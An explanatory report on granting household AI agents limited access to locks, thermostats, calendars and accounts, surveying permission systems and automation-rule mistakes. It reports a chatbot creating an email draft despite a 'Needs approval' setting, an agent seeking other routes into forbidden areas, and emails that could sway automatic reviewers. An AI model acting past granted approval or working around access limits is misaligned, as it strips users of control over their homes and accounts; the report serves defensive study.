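# Safe delegation to AI agents that control household devices and personal accounts

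## What people hand over to a personal agent

A personal agent is a language model that acts for a person by operating devices, apps and accounts. It can unlock a door, move an appointment or pay for groceries, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that someone must then act on. By October 2026, many people had agents booking dinner tables, planning trips and sorting their inboxes, according to AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). A person delegating to an agent has to decide, roughly in this order, what it may reach, what to tell it to do, whose wishes count when several people share the home, when it must ask before acting, how to monitor it, and how to revoke its access.

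In an example household, Ana and Ben live with their fifteen-year-old daughter, Mia, and Jo comes to clean every Tuesday. The front door has a smart lock that opens with a code or a phone, and the thermostat follows a weekly schedule. Ana and Ben share a shopping account with a saved card, and each has an inbox. Ana set up the agent and connected all of this to it, including Ben's inbox, with his agreement. This makes her the account holder, the person whose account controls the devices or the agent. Jo is a bystander, someone the agent affects who did not set it up and may not know it exists. Anyone who emails Ana or Ben is also a bystander.

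### How a request becomes an action

Suppose Jo writes to Ben that Thursday would suit better than Tuesday this week, and Ana tells the agent to sort out the cleaning. The agent's language model only produces text, and an ordinary program acts on it. The program gives the model Ana's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in those details. The first call might be to search Ben's inbox for messages from Jo. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next call. Later calls might move the calendar entry, shift the warm period on the thermostat and change the hours when Jo's door code works, even though Ana's request did not mention the lock. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to Ana instead of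 another call.

An agent's calls to a home either read its state or change it. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes built by the appliance maker Midea and four universities, is typical. The model can look up the room layout, the devices in a room, their current settings and the operations each one accepts. It can then send an action that names a device, an operation and its parameters, such as "thermostat, set temperature, 20 degrees". If the device doesn't support the operation or the value is out of range, the simulator rejects the action and leaves the home unchanged. Otherwise, it updates the home to a new state determined by the current state and the action.

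A task that changes the home counts as a success only if the final state meets the goal and unrelated devices are unchanged. A real thermostat can reject an impossible temperature, but it can't compare the result with the goal, because nobody in a real home has written the goal down in a form that a program could check.

Before a service accepts these calls, the agent must prove that the account's owner let it in. It does this by attaching an access token, a string of characters that the service issued to it. OAuth is the standard way to get a token. Ana signs in on the service's own site and approves the access the agent requests, and the service then issues the token, so the agent never receives the password. The token usually carries a list of what it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024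 for describing tools to a model and carrying its calls and their results. It lets a service build one connection that many agents can use.

Most people will never see these terms; product menus offer "connectors" or "plugins" instead. According to the automation company Zapier, a plugin in ChatGPT is the package a person installs, and MCP is the layer underneath.

A person can also let an agent sign in to websites with their saved passwords, which OpenAI's agent has been able to do since December 2, 2026. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the person approves the sign-in, and the agent then stays signed in until the session expires or the person clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model does not see the password when the person uses the password manager 1Password. But a signed-in session has no list of permitted actions, so unless something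 else restricts the agent, it can reach whatever the site would show the person.

### The products of late 2026

Alexa+ and Gemini for Home grew out of voice assistants, so they started with the home. Alexa+, Amazon's assistant rebuilt on language models, operates the lights, locks and thermostats that a person has linked to an Amazon account. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reports that in July 2026 Amazon was adding tools that let smart-home brands build deeper features into Alexa+, as well as Amazon Wallet, which lets people pay for bookings by voice.

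Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when a command fits several devices, Gemini can now ask which one the person meant instead of guessing. Asking what a command means is different from asking permission to carry it out, and a product can do one well and lack the other. The same update let people with several Nest thermostats switch them all to an energy-saving mode with one press, and it previewed phone-based keys for compatible locks.

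Google Home now has an MCP connection, in early access, that lets personal agents create and update household automations. Instead of sending the thermostat a command, an agent with this access can write a rule that Google Home runs by itself. The rule stays in place after the conversation ends.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots started as agents that act across a person's accounts, apps and services. Meta launched Muse a few weeks before OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. Voorhees mentions in *OpenAI's Dots* that a Muse can also join a person's private network through Tailscale, a service that links someone's own computers to each other. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that neither product should get Kovetz's own email, banking details or health records. Kovetz worries that outsiders could exploit an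 agent, and that an agent could overreach by taking actions or reading data beyond the task its user gave it.

A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's launch report, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Dots were first available on the more expensive plans, and OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. In one, a dot notices, without being asked to look, that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. An agent of this kind uses its access whether or not the person has given it a task that day.

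People can connect a growing number of accounts to an agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), in October alone ChatGPT gained connections to iCloud Mail and Calendar, and a feature that reads a person's financial accounts became available to free users in the United States. OpenAI offers dots on personal plans only to people aged 18 and over, according to its *Getting started with your dot*, so a teenager can live with a dot every day but cannot have their own.

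Voorhees found that a new dot could use only its own virtual computer at first and asked for each further tool when a task called for it. The requests felt natural and made it comfortable to keep expanding what the dot could do. Adding tools gradually is a sensible way to avoid giving an agent everything on the first day, but it can also leave the agent with a lot of access that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

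Keverenge reports that a dot uses read-only tools when it does background research on its own initiative. In one demonstration, a dot suggested dinner, prepared the order its user picked, and waited for approval before placing it. Users can add Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and they always handle password changes themselves. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

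For the apps that people connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels, though not every account or app offers all of them:

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing: it asks before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Reads, and makes changes that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk |
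| Allow all actions | Everything the app supports |

OpenAI labels the last level as carrying elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app. An action above the low-risk level may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse it. Examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase, changing security settings and sharing health or financial details. These are all actions on an account. The examples don't include unlocking a front door, which may be the hardest action for Ana's household to undo.

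### From rules to plain requests

Well before personal agents, people automated their homes with automation rules, which are instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". Researchers also call them trigger-action rules. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", opened in 2011 and let anyone connect two online services with one such rule, such as saving a copy of a photo to one service when it appears on another. SmartThings, which began as a crowdfunding project in 2012 and has belonged to Samsung since 2014, used a hub in the home to apply rules to locks, lamps and motion sensors.

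The "if" part of a rule can refer to an event, which happens at one moment (the door opens), or to a state, which lasts for a time (the door is open). Suppose Ana writes the rule "if the front door opens while the heating is on, turn the heating off." Jo props the door open, and ten minutes later the heating comes on by schedule. The heating stays on because the door opened before the heating started. Ana wanted the rule to apply whenever the door was open, but she wrote one that applies only at the moment it opens. Researchers have sorted mistakes like this one into classes, which belong under the topic of how people give instructions.

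Voice assistants let people give single commands without filling in forms, and language models then let them hand over whole errands the same way. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could, for example, plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), an announcement OpenAI now marks as outdated. Automation rules are still in use, however. Since September 2026 a change in a connected app can start a task in ChatGPT, with a language model carrying out the "do that" part of the rule. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the person has looked at it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

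This history matters because researchers have studied rule-based homes for more than a decade, while studies of personal agents in real households are still new. Much of the older work should apply, because the locks and thermostats are the same kinds of device, the people who share them still disagree about the temperature, and it is still hard to say exactly what one wants. When SMH-Bench tested 13 models, all of them did worse at setting up lasting rules than at carrying out simple commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on average, succeeded on 94 to 95 percent of the simple commands and 64 to 71 percent of the rules, depending on how the test was run. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in that test, so the scores are probably outdated. The gap between commands and rules is less likely to be outdated, since a lasting rule has to be right about situations that have not come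 up yet.

Other findings may not carry over to agents. An automation rule does the same thing every time, so a household gets used to it, or reads it and fixes it. An agent interprets each request afresh, so two identical requests can lead to different steps. It also improvises, as with Jo's door code, which Ana never mentioned. Sometimes that will help. A model may detect that "turn the heating off" makes no sense in a frost, whereas a rule would run anyway. An IFTTT rule connects services that somebody chose in advance, but an agent chooses which services to connect as it works, so a line in an email to Ben can end up changing who can open the front door.

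Older findings about people, such as what they struggle to express and who in a home gets to decide, are probably the safest to apply to AI agents. Error rates are much less safe to apply, since a model catches some mistakes that a rule would carry out and makes others of its own. The exception is an agent that writes rules into a system like Google Home, because it creates ordinary automation rules, to which the older research applies almost unchanged.

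## Granting access: limiting what the agent can reach

Before Ana's agent can do anything, Ana has to decide what it may reach. Under least privilege, an old principle in computer security, a program should have only the access its task needs. Security researchers call excess access overprivilege. It does no harm as long as the agent understands every request and makes no mistakes, but when something goes wrong, everything the agent can reach is at risk. An agent that only needs the thermostat is therefore safer if it can't also unlock the front door.

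The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app. An app's developer can list the access it needs in advance, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines excess as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's request, and notes that this set is often unknown beforehand. Ana therefore has to estimate what access a task will need, and the available permissions determine how closely she can match it.

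### Excess access in SmartThings apps

Some of the clearest figures on excess access in homes come from a 2016 paper by Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, which examined apps that outside developers wrote for SmartThings. Each app requested "capabilities", bundles of commands it could send and readings it could take. The lock capability, for example, contained the commands to lock and unlock a door and a reading of whether it was locked.

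SmartThings ran the apps on its own closed servers, so the researchers could not observe them running. Instead, they downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the store, along with 132 device handlers, the programs that translate between SmartThings and a physical device. The public documentation listed only 66 of the 93 commands, so they found a way to query SmartThings for the full list. They then wrote a tool that went through each app's code and recorded every command and reading it used. They counted anything an app could reach but did not use as excess access. The researchers read the code themselves where the tool was likely to misread it.

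"Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications" reports that 276 SmartThings apps, or 55 percent of those studied, used only part of a capability they had requested. One app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command but also received the unlock command, because SmartThings did not offer one without the other.

In addition, 213 apps, or 43 percent, received whole capabilities that they never used. This happened because SmartThings gave apps access to everything a device could do. A person installing a battery monitor saw a list of battery-powered devices and picked some. If the door lock was among them, the monitor could read its battery level, open the door and set new entry codes. A developer who asked only for the battery level had no way to decline the rest. The 43 percent is a low estimate because the researchers assumed that each app was connected to the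 devices with the fewest capabilities.

Fernandes and colleagues found 68 apps that used functions they had never requested. For example, one app that woke people by slowly brightening the lamps also changed the lamps' color. This use was harmless, but it made the flaw harder to fix, because removing the extra access would have broken these apps.

The researchers also asked 22 SmartThings users about a battery monitor. Seventeen were interested in installing it and 20 would have let it monitor their door lock, but only three realized it could send their door codes to someone else. All 22 said this would upset them. The survey was small and nobody installed anything, but the participants were enthusiasts with an average of 15 apps each, so newcomers would probably have been no better at recognizing the risk.

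Even a careful user who installed an app by a careful developer could give away the door codes, because the fault was in how SmartThings divided up access. Fernandes and colleagues recommended dividing it by risk. Turning an oven on can start a fire, whereas turning it off at the wrong moment can only ruin a meal, so permission for one shouldn't include the other. *Tyche* (2018) developed this idea into a proposal for risk-based permissions in smart homes. The difficulty is that the same action carries different risks on different devices. Switching off an alarm, for example, matters more than switching off a lamp. Finer divisions also give people more permissions to understand and set.

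### What has changed since 2016

Samsung has retired the apps that the researchers studied, so the 55 percent figure doesn't describe any app that Ana could install today. Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced the end of the programming system behind them, and SmartThings then set the shutdown for December 31, 2022.

SmartThings' permissions have improved too. According to its *API Access App Setup*, an outside app now asks separately to read devices, to control them, and to rename or delete them, and each permission can cover one device or all of them. A battery monitor can ask to read the lock without being able to open it. But no permission covers a single command, so an app or agent that only locks the door must still ask for control of the lock, which includes unlocking it.

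Google Home's default permission covers the devices a person selects, while an advanced permission covers the whole home, according to Google's *HomePlatformOAuthScope*. Existing users have to consent again before an app can move to the advanced permission.

Permissions also differ in how long they last. SmartThings lets people create personal access tokens for their own programs, and these now expire after 24 hours. Tokens created before December 30, 2024 could last up to 50 years, according to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*. Even a narrow permission can turn into permission creep if it lasts for decades, as the home and the agent change.

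### How a permission system works

Suppose Ana wants the agent to see her calendar but leave her work meetings alone. A permission system has to turn that wish into a rule that can block a particular tool call. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides this process into three stages and uses them to compare 21 designs that let individual users set permissions for their agents.

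Ana begins by stating what she wants. Six of the designs let people write this in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Five others skip this step. The rest require more work, such as labeling data as private or public, writing rules in a set format or, in one case, writing program code.

The system then derives a precise policy specifying which calls the agent may make and with what details. If Ana chose "never" for deleting events, her choice needs almost no translation. If she wrote "leave my work meetings alone", the system has to determine which entries are work meetings, and many designs use a language model for this. Other designs have a model predict the whole policy from Ana's request, so she never states one. Errors at this stage are easy to miss because the system then enforces the wrong policy reliably.

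The last step is enforcement, which happens each time the agent tries to act. Under fixed enforcement, ordinary code compares the call with the policy, and the same call always gets the same answer. The alternatives are an automatic reviewer, which is a model that judges whether the action may run, and an approval prompt, which asks Ana to decide. An automatic reviewer can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But because it works by reading text, a cleverly worded email might sway it, which can't happen to code that only checks whether a date falls in January.

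Fixed checks need not make an agent much less useful. A design by Ji and colleagues labels each tool and checks the agent's actions against written rules. In their benchmark tests, it blocked every attack, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. However, they were testing their own design, and they used prepared tasks. A household's messier requests could lead to more wrong refusals. An earlier design, IsolateGPT, which keeps apps apart from each other, lowered task success by up to 34 percent in the same tests. How much usefulness an agent loses seems to depend a lot on how the design sets its limits.

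Michael and Roesner identified three aims across the 21 designs. Twelve designs keep the user's effort low, 11 use formal rules, and 12 have fixed enforcement. None fully achieves all three, though this is partly a judgement of degree, since their lists place one design, FORGE, under all three. The aims are in tension because formal rules take effort to write and ordinary language needs interpreting. Still, several designs achieve two, and the researchers see no technical obstacle to combining all three.

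None of the designs with formal rules comes with a proof that the code enforcing those rules works correctly. Only six of the 21 designs clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. Only one covers the case where one of several users is malicious, although members of a household can have different rights over the same lock. The survey covers work available by early June 2026, and 12 of the 21 were preprints when the researchers counted them, so newer designs may have closed some of these gaps.

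### Five products tried by hand

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works with files on a person's computer), OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in chat mode and agent mode. They set up each product with a new account and, where possible, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They asked each agent to do tasks that used this access, repeated the tasks under every available setting, and then withdrew the access to check whether the agent had lost it.

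The Claude chatbot has three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Researchers found that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. The researchers think an automatic reviewer made the decision without telling the user, though they could not see inside the product. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

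Creating an unsent draft is among the least harmful things an agent can do in an inbox, but it matters that the setting didn't work as labeled. The only sure way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. Someone who chose "Needs approval" for a door lock would expect a prompt every time.

In Claude Cowork, the researchers could not take back access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without access, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, the only remedies were changing the computer's own settings, where possible, or uninstalling the app.

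ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission. The researchers found no way to approve anything in advance, though OpenAI's four permission levels now make that possible. In contrast, ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a browser on OpenAI's servers, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail freely. Codex came closest to giving people a clear choice. Its automatic reviewer was off by default and had a visible switch, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

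Two researchers ran these tests on products that change from month to month, and both companies have since released newer models. The results are best read as a reason to try out a setting before relying on it. They also show that people had few options between answering constant prompts and trusting a reviewer they couldn't see. Frequent prompts also cause problems, because people who tire of them tend to approve too much.

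### AC4A, a design based on trees of resources

Michael and Roesner say two designs come closest to meeting all three aims. One, Prudentia, prompts the user too often. Sharma and Grossman (2026) built the other, AC4A ("access control for agents"), to limit an agent to part of an account.

AC4A arranges an account's contents as a tree. In a calendar, each year branches into months and each month into days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, which for a calendar is read, write or create. Write covers changing and deleting entries, while create covers only adding new ones. A permission for a month includes all its days, so "January 2027, read" lets the agent see every entry in that month but not change them.

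Suppose Ana has granted exactly that, and the agent tries to read her calendar from January 1 to February 15. The check runs as follows:

1. AC4A intercepts the call before it reaches the calendar.
2. A function supplied by the calendar app translates the call into the permissions it needs. This one needs to read January and February 2027, if the function rounds up to whole months.
3. AC4A takes the permissions Ana has granted for the same action and subtracts them from the need, one at a time. January drops out and February is left.
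4. Because something is left, AC4A refuses the call and shows Ana the missing part.

Let *N* be the resources a call needs for one action and *G*₁, …, *G*ₖ the resources granted for that action. The check starts with *R*₀ = *N* and computes *R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁ − *G*ᵢ for each grant. The call goes through only if *R*ₖ is empty, and a call that needs several actions must pass the check for each one. The subtraction is allowed to overestimate what is missing. An overestimate may cause an unnecessary refusal, but it never gives the agent access that Ana didn't grant.

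Instead of building permissions by hand, Ana can write "grant access to my calendar for January", and a language model proposes a permission for her to check. An optional mode lets the model add any permissions the agent needs without asking anyone. Sharma and Grossman call this mode insecure and recommend it only for experiments or for cases where keeping a log is enough.

The AC4A paper demonstrates its permission system with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June 2026 in the calendar could look for free days that month, but could not read July or add an event on June 29. It needed separate permissions to search for flights, book one particular flight and read the card details. The same permissions worked for an agent using a web browser, because AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

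The demonstrations show that the check can work on real services. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so the results don't show how often the check would refuse a request during an ordinary week of errands. The researchers also didn't test whether people choose sensible permissions.

AC4A also depends on the translation in step 2. If the calendar's function reports that a call needs only January when it also reads into February, AC4A will let the call through. On web pages, anything not listed as protected stays visible, and a redesign can make the list out of date. Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep the biggest practical limitation. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A as having fixed enforcement because the apps supply the translation functions, and an app could use a language model inside one. Sharma and Grossman's printed examples are ordinary code, so a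 version of AC4A that allowed only ordinary code would qualify.

### Home Assistant's limited and full interfaces

Few services offer access controls as fine-grained as AC4A's trees, but Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, has a simpler way to limit an agent's access. Through its built-in interface for language models, announced in May 2024, a model can use only the devices the user has chosen to expose and can't perform administrative tasks (Home Assistant, 2024).

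If Ana exposes the lamps and the thermostat but not the lock, the agent can't unlock the door through this interface, even if an email contains instructions to do so, because the program will operate only the devices she has exposed. Ana chooses them once on a settings page, without writing any rules.

The limited interface is too narrow for some jobs. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) wanted agents that could repair a home's failed automations and recover from power cuts, so they connected them to Home Assistant's full programming interface instead. That interface manages devices, connected services and automations.

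To make up for the wider access, the researchers gave the agent a temporary token that a user could revoke at any time, blocked its access to the operating system and network settings, and left critical devices out of the test home. When they asked for information from the forbidden areas, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed. They report this as an informal check, without counting attempts. The agent's search for another route illustrates why the limit has to be enforced outside the model.

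Home Assistant now offers both limited and full access through MCP, the standard that connects agents to services. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a set of tools called "Device control", which reaches only exposed devices, and another called "Home Assistant", which can read everything, including logs and history, and perform any action. The address it recommends giving to an agent offers every set of tools by default, with the read-only setting off, so someone who follows the standard steps grants the most access available. However, connecting at that level requires an administrator's account, and a separate address offers only "Device control".

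Tools in Home Assistant can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", and Home Assistant treats an unlabeled tool as the riskiest kind. The labels help the model by describing how a tool behaves, but the model still decides whether to use it. The read-only setting is stronger because it removes every tool that lacks the read-only label.

### Moving one dental appointment

Ana asks the agent to move her dental appointment from January 14, 2027, to the following week. She could give it access to her whole online account, including her calendar, mail, contacts and files, as a signed-in browser session would. Or she could give it access to only one calendar for one month, as in AC4A.

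| | Whole account | One calendar, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read | Every calendar for every year, all mail, contacts and files | Every January entry in that calendar, including other medical visits and the days Jo comes |
| The agent can change | Any entry or file, and the account's settings; it can also send mail as Ana | Any January entry in that calendar |
| A mistake could | Delete years of entries, or send a private file to the wrong person | Move or delete another January entry |
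| Strangers can reach the agent through | Any email to Ana | Text in a January entry, such as an invitation |

Access to Ana's mailbox extends the agent's reach the furthest beyond the accounts she connected. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read her mail may be able to get into others.

Ana could go further and let the agent read all of January but write only on the 14th and the 21st. The agent could still delete other entries on those two days, because AC4A's write permission covers deletion. It would also learn when Jo comes in February, because Jo's entry is marked as repeating every Tuesday.

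Narrow access can keep the agent from finishing a task on its own. If the dentist has nothing free until February, the agent has to stop and ask. Changing the calendar also doesn't notify the dentist, so the agent needs to send a message or use the practice's booking page. One more narrow permission could cover this. Sharma and Grossman describe Progent, a design that can restrict an email tool to particular recipients, here the dental practice. Without such a tool, Ana could write to the dentist herself and leave the calendar to the agent.

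The product she uses may not let her limit the agent to one month of her calendar. OpenAI's four permission levels, for example, separate reading from changing but don't restrict calendar access by date. She could get fairly close by keeping the appointments the agent manages in a separate calendar, if her calendar service can connect that calendar without the others.

### The requirement for initial access

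An agent should start with access only to the devices, calendars or folders that its tasks need. Permission to read data should not include permission to change it, and permission to run a safe command should not include permission to run a dangerous one. Ordinary program code should check every call against these limits. The SmartThings study is strong evidence for dividing access this way, because it measured what happened in a real app store without such divisions. The evidence for detailed limits like AC4A's is weaker, mostly demonstrations and benchmarks.

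For Ana's household, this means giving the agent access to the lamps and thermostat first, letting it read one calendar, and leaving out the lock until a task needs it. If her product can't allow locking without also allowing unlocking, an approval prompt has to prevent unwanted unlocking, and she should test that prompt on something harmless before relying on it for the front door.

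## Giving instructions: how household automations go wrong

An agent with limited access can still act on faulty instructions. An agent that can operate only the front door can leave it unlocked all night if Ana's request, or the rule the agent writes from it, misses a case. Such a request or rule is a misconfiguration, meaning a setting, rule or instruction that makes a system do something other than what the person intended. Most research on misconfiguration in homes is about people writing automation rules, which agents can now write too.

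### A front door that stays unlocked

Suppose Ana's home has two rules. One locks all the doors at 22:00, and the other unlocks the front door when someone in the family comes home. Each rule makes sense, and they work well together on most evenings. But if Ben comes home after 22:00, the second rule unlocks the front door and neither rule locks it again that night.

| Time | What happens | Front door afterwards |
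|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The locking rule runs | Locked |
| 22:30 | Ben arrives and the unlocking rule runs | Unlocked |
| 22:31 | Ben goes in and shuts the door, which starts no rule | Unlocked |
| 22:35 | The five-minute mark passes and nothing happens | Unlocked |
| 22:00 the next day | The locking rule runs again | Locked |

The door stays unlocked for 23 and a half hours unless someone locks it by hand. Ana took "lock the doors at 22:00" to mean "keep the doors locked from 22:00", but the rule acts only at 22:00. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes almost the same pair of rules and points out that the owner might expect the evening rule to lock the door again after a late arrival.

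The missing rule is "if the front door has been unlocked for five minutes while it is night, lock it". Because it depends on how long the door has been unlocked, it works whatever the cause. A more obvious rule, locking the door five minutes after someone comes home, would miss Mia unlocking it by hand at 23:00 to let the cat out.

Ana still needs the 22:00 rule, so it takes two rules to express what she would describe as one wish. If someone unlocks the door at 21:00, the five minutes run out at 21:05, before night begins, so the new rule does not run.

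### Nine classes of error

In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error* (2019), Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner gathered nine classes of mistake from earlier research and judged how much software could do about each without the user's help.

| Error | Example in Ana's home | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten reversal | A rule turns the porch light on at 18:00, and no rule turns it off | Detect it, but Ana must judge |
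| Conflicting rules | One rule locks the front door at night and another unlocks it | Detect it, but Ana must judge |
| Chained rules | A rule turns the heating up, and the warmer room sets off another rule that opens the window | Detect it, but Ana must judge |
| Two events joined | "If Jo arrives and it turns 9:00, message me" works only if both happen at the same instant | Detect and prevent it |
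| Two states joined | "If the door is open and the heating is on, message me" could mean one message or a constant stream | Detect and prevent it |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 23:00 although Ben is still out, because Ana left out "if everyone is home" | Nothing without knowing what Ana wants |
| Missing action | The 22:00 rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement door | Nothing without knowing what Ana wants |
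| Secrecy violation | A rule copies doorbell photos to an album that the neighbors can see | Detect it, but Ana must judge |
| Integrity violation | A rule opens the garage when an email mentions a delivery, and anyone can send one | Detect it, but Ana must judge |

The entries in the last column differ because some mistakes are more visible in the rules than others. A program can detect that a rule joins two events and reject it, since hardly anyone could want such a rule. It can also find two rules that operate the same lock in opposite directions, but it can't determine which one Ana wants to take priority. If she forgets the basement door, her rule looks the same as one written by someone who leaves the basement open on purpose.

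Palekar and colleagues then tried to make each of the nine mistakes on eight platforms, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT, as they stood in January 2019. Only Stringify and SmartRules prevented any mistakes by design, and both prevented only joined events and joined states. The other platforms avoided some errors only because they lacked the features needed to make them. IFTTT, for example, could not join two triggers. All eight platforms accepted forgotten reversals and conflicting rules, so any of them would have saved Ana's pair of lock rules without a warning.

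This test showed which mistakes were possible, but not how often people made them, and the platforms have changed since. The classes of mistakes should stay relevant longer, because they follow from how rules work.

The researchers also suggested ways to find mistakes that depend on intent. A platform could compare a new rule with those of many other households and show, for example, that most people who turn a light on at a set time also turn it off. That would catch common omissions but not unusual ones. A platform could also show the user a test question, such as whether the door should be locked or unlocked at 21:00. For Ana, a useful question would be "Ben comes home at 22:30. Should the door be locked at 23:00?" She could answer it without knowing anything about rules. However, it is difficult to choose a few useful questions.

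### How people read rules

Confusion between events and states explains the door example and several rows of the table. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports two user studies on the difference. Participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing rules to produce a given behavior.

Huang and Cakmak also divide actions into three kinds. Sending an email is instantaneous. Brewing coffee is extended because it takes a while and then ends. Turning on a light is sustained because the light stays on until something turns it off. Only sustained actions need a reversal, yet "send an email" and "turn on the light" look the same on a rule-making screen. A rule can also interrupt an extended action, for example by switching off the kitchen sockets while the coffee is still brewing.

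The evidence that better wording helps is mixed. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, found that they tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" may not have helped them tell events from states any better than "if" did.

In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues tested whether people could predict what a faulty rule would do. They identified ten classes of bug, involving the order of events, timing, or wrong expectations about the system. In an online study, 153 participants looked at rules the researchers had written, half of which contained one of these bugs. For most classes, the bug made it harder to predict the rule's behavior correctly.

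An agent may ask Ana to approve a rule instead of having her write it, but she can still misread it. If she thinks "lock the doors at 22:00" means that the doors will stay locked after 22:00, she will approve the rule for the same reason she would have written it.

### Mistakes in rules that people actually used

Experiments with prepared tasks can't show how common these mistakes are in homes. Nandi and Ernst, in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (2016), examined 96 rules that users of openHAB, open-source smart-home software, had written and shared. Their tool analyzed the action part of each rule, worked out which changes in the home could affect the result, and compared those with the triggers the user had written. It found that 77 of the rules, or 80 percent, lacked at least one trigger.

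One user, for example, wanted Christmas lamps to be on whenever people were home and awake. The rule checked both conditions but ran only when the household woke up, so the lamps stayed off if everyone came home already awake. The missing event was people arriving home. Because nothing happens when a rule fails to run, this error is harder to notice than the one in the table's porch light rule, which ran too often because it lacked a condition.

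The 80 percent figure includes rules that could misbehave but may never have caused trouble. The tool also assumed that the action part of each rule was right. But the people who wrote these rules were comfortable writing them in a programming language, so lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the omissions.

In a more recent study, *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2025), Anik, Gao and colleagues collected 438 discussions posted on the Home Assistant user forum between March and August 2022. They kept the 190 in which someone had shared their configuration file and accepted a concrete answer. In 129 of these (68 percent), the person had already written an automation and couldn't get it to work. Another 52 asked how to build something, and nine asked how to improve an automation that already worked.

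The researchers sorted the 129 faults into 19 kinds. Some were trivial to fix but hard to see. One automation never ran because its owner had written "On" and "Off" where Home Assistant expected "on" and "off". Another person wanted a rule to apply at night and required the time to be both "after sunset" and "before sunrise". Home Assistant checks both conditions within a single calendar day, and no time of day is both before that day's sunrise and after its sunset. Ana's missing lock rule would also fail silently if she defined "night" this way.

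Other faults came from the devices. A rule meant to announce the end of a wash went off every few minutes because the power sensor kept dropping out and coming back. Adding a condition that ignored changes from "no reading" to a number fixed the problem, but few people would think to add it before seeing the fault.

Anik and colleagues ran the 129 faulty files through six checking tools, including Home Assistant's own. Together the tools found only 14 of the known faults and fixed none, and 41 percent of their reports were confusing. The tools reported only formatting problems, such as misplaced quotation marks, so a file can pass these checks and still describe the wrong behavior.

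People go to a forum when they're stuck, so these discussions are weak evidence of how many automations fail overall. They also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ana would have no reason to ask for help with her lock rules until she found the door unlocked one morning.

### Stating what must stay true

A person can state what should always or never happen in the home instead of working out every rule. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that takes such statements, called properties, and writes or repairs the rules to match.

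They began by asking 71 people with smart devices for ten statements each about how a home should behave. Almost all the answers fitted seven templates, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". AutoTap offers these as menus and turns each choice into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its template for durations is "[state] should never be active for more than [time]". For the door, it becomes

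¬F(5 min ∗ unlocked)

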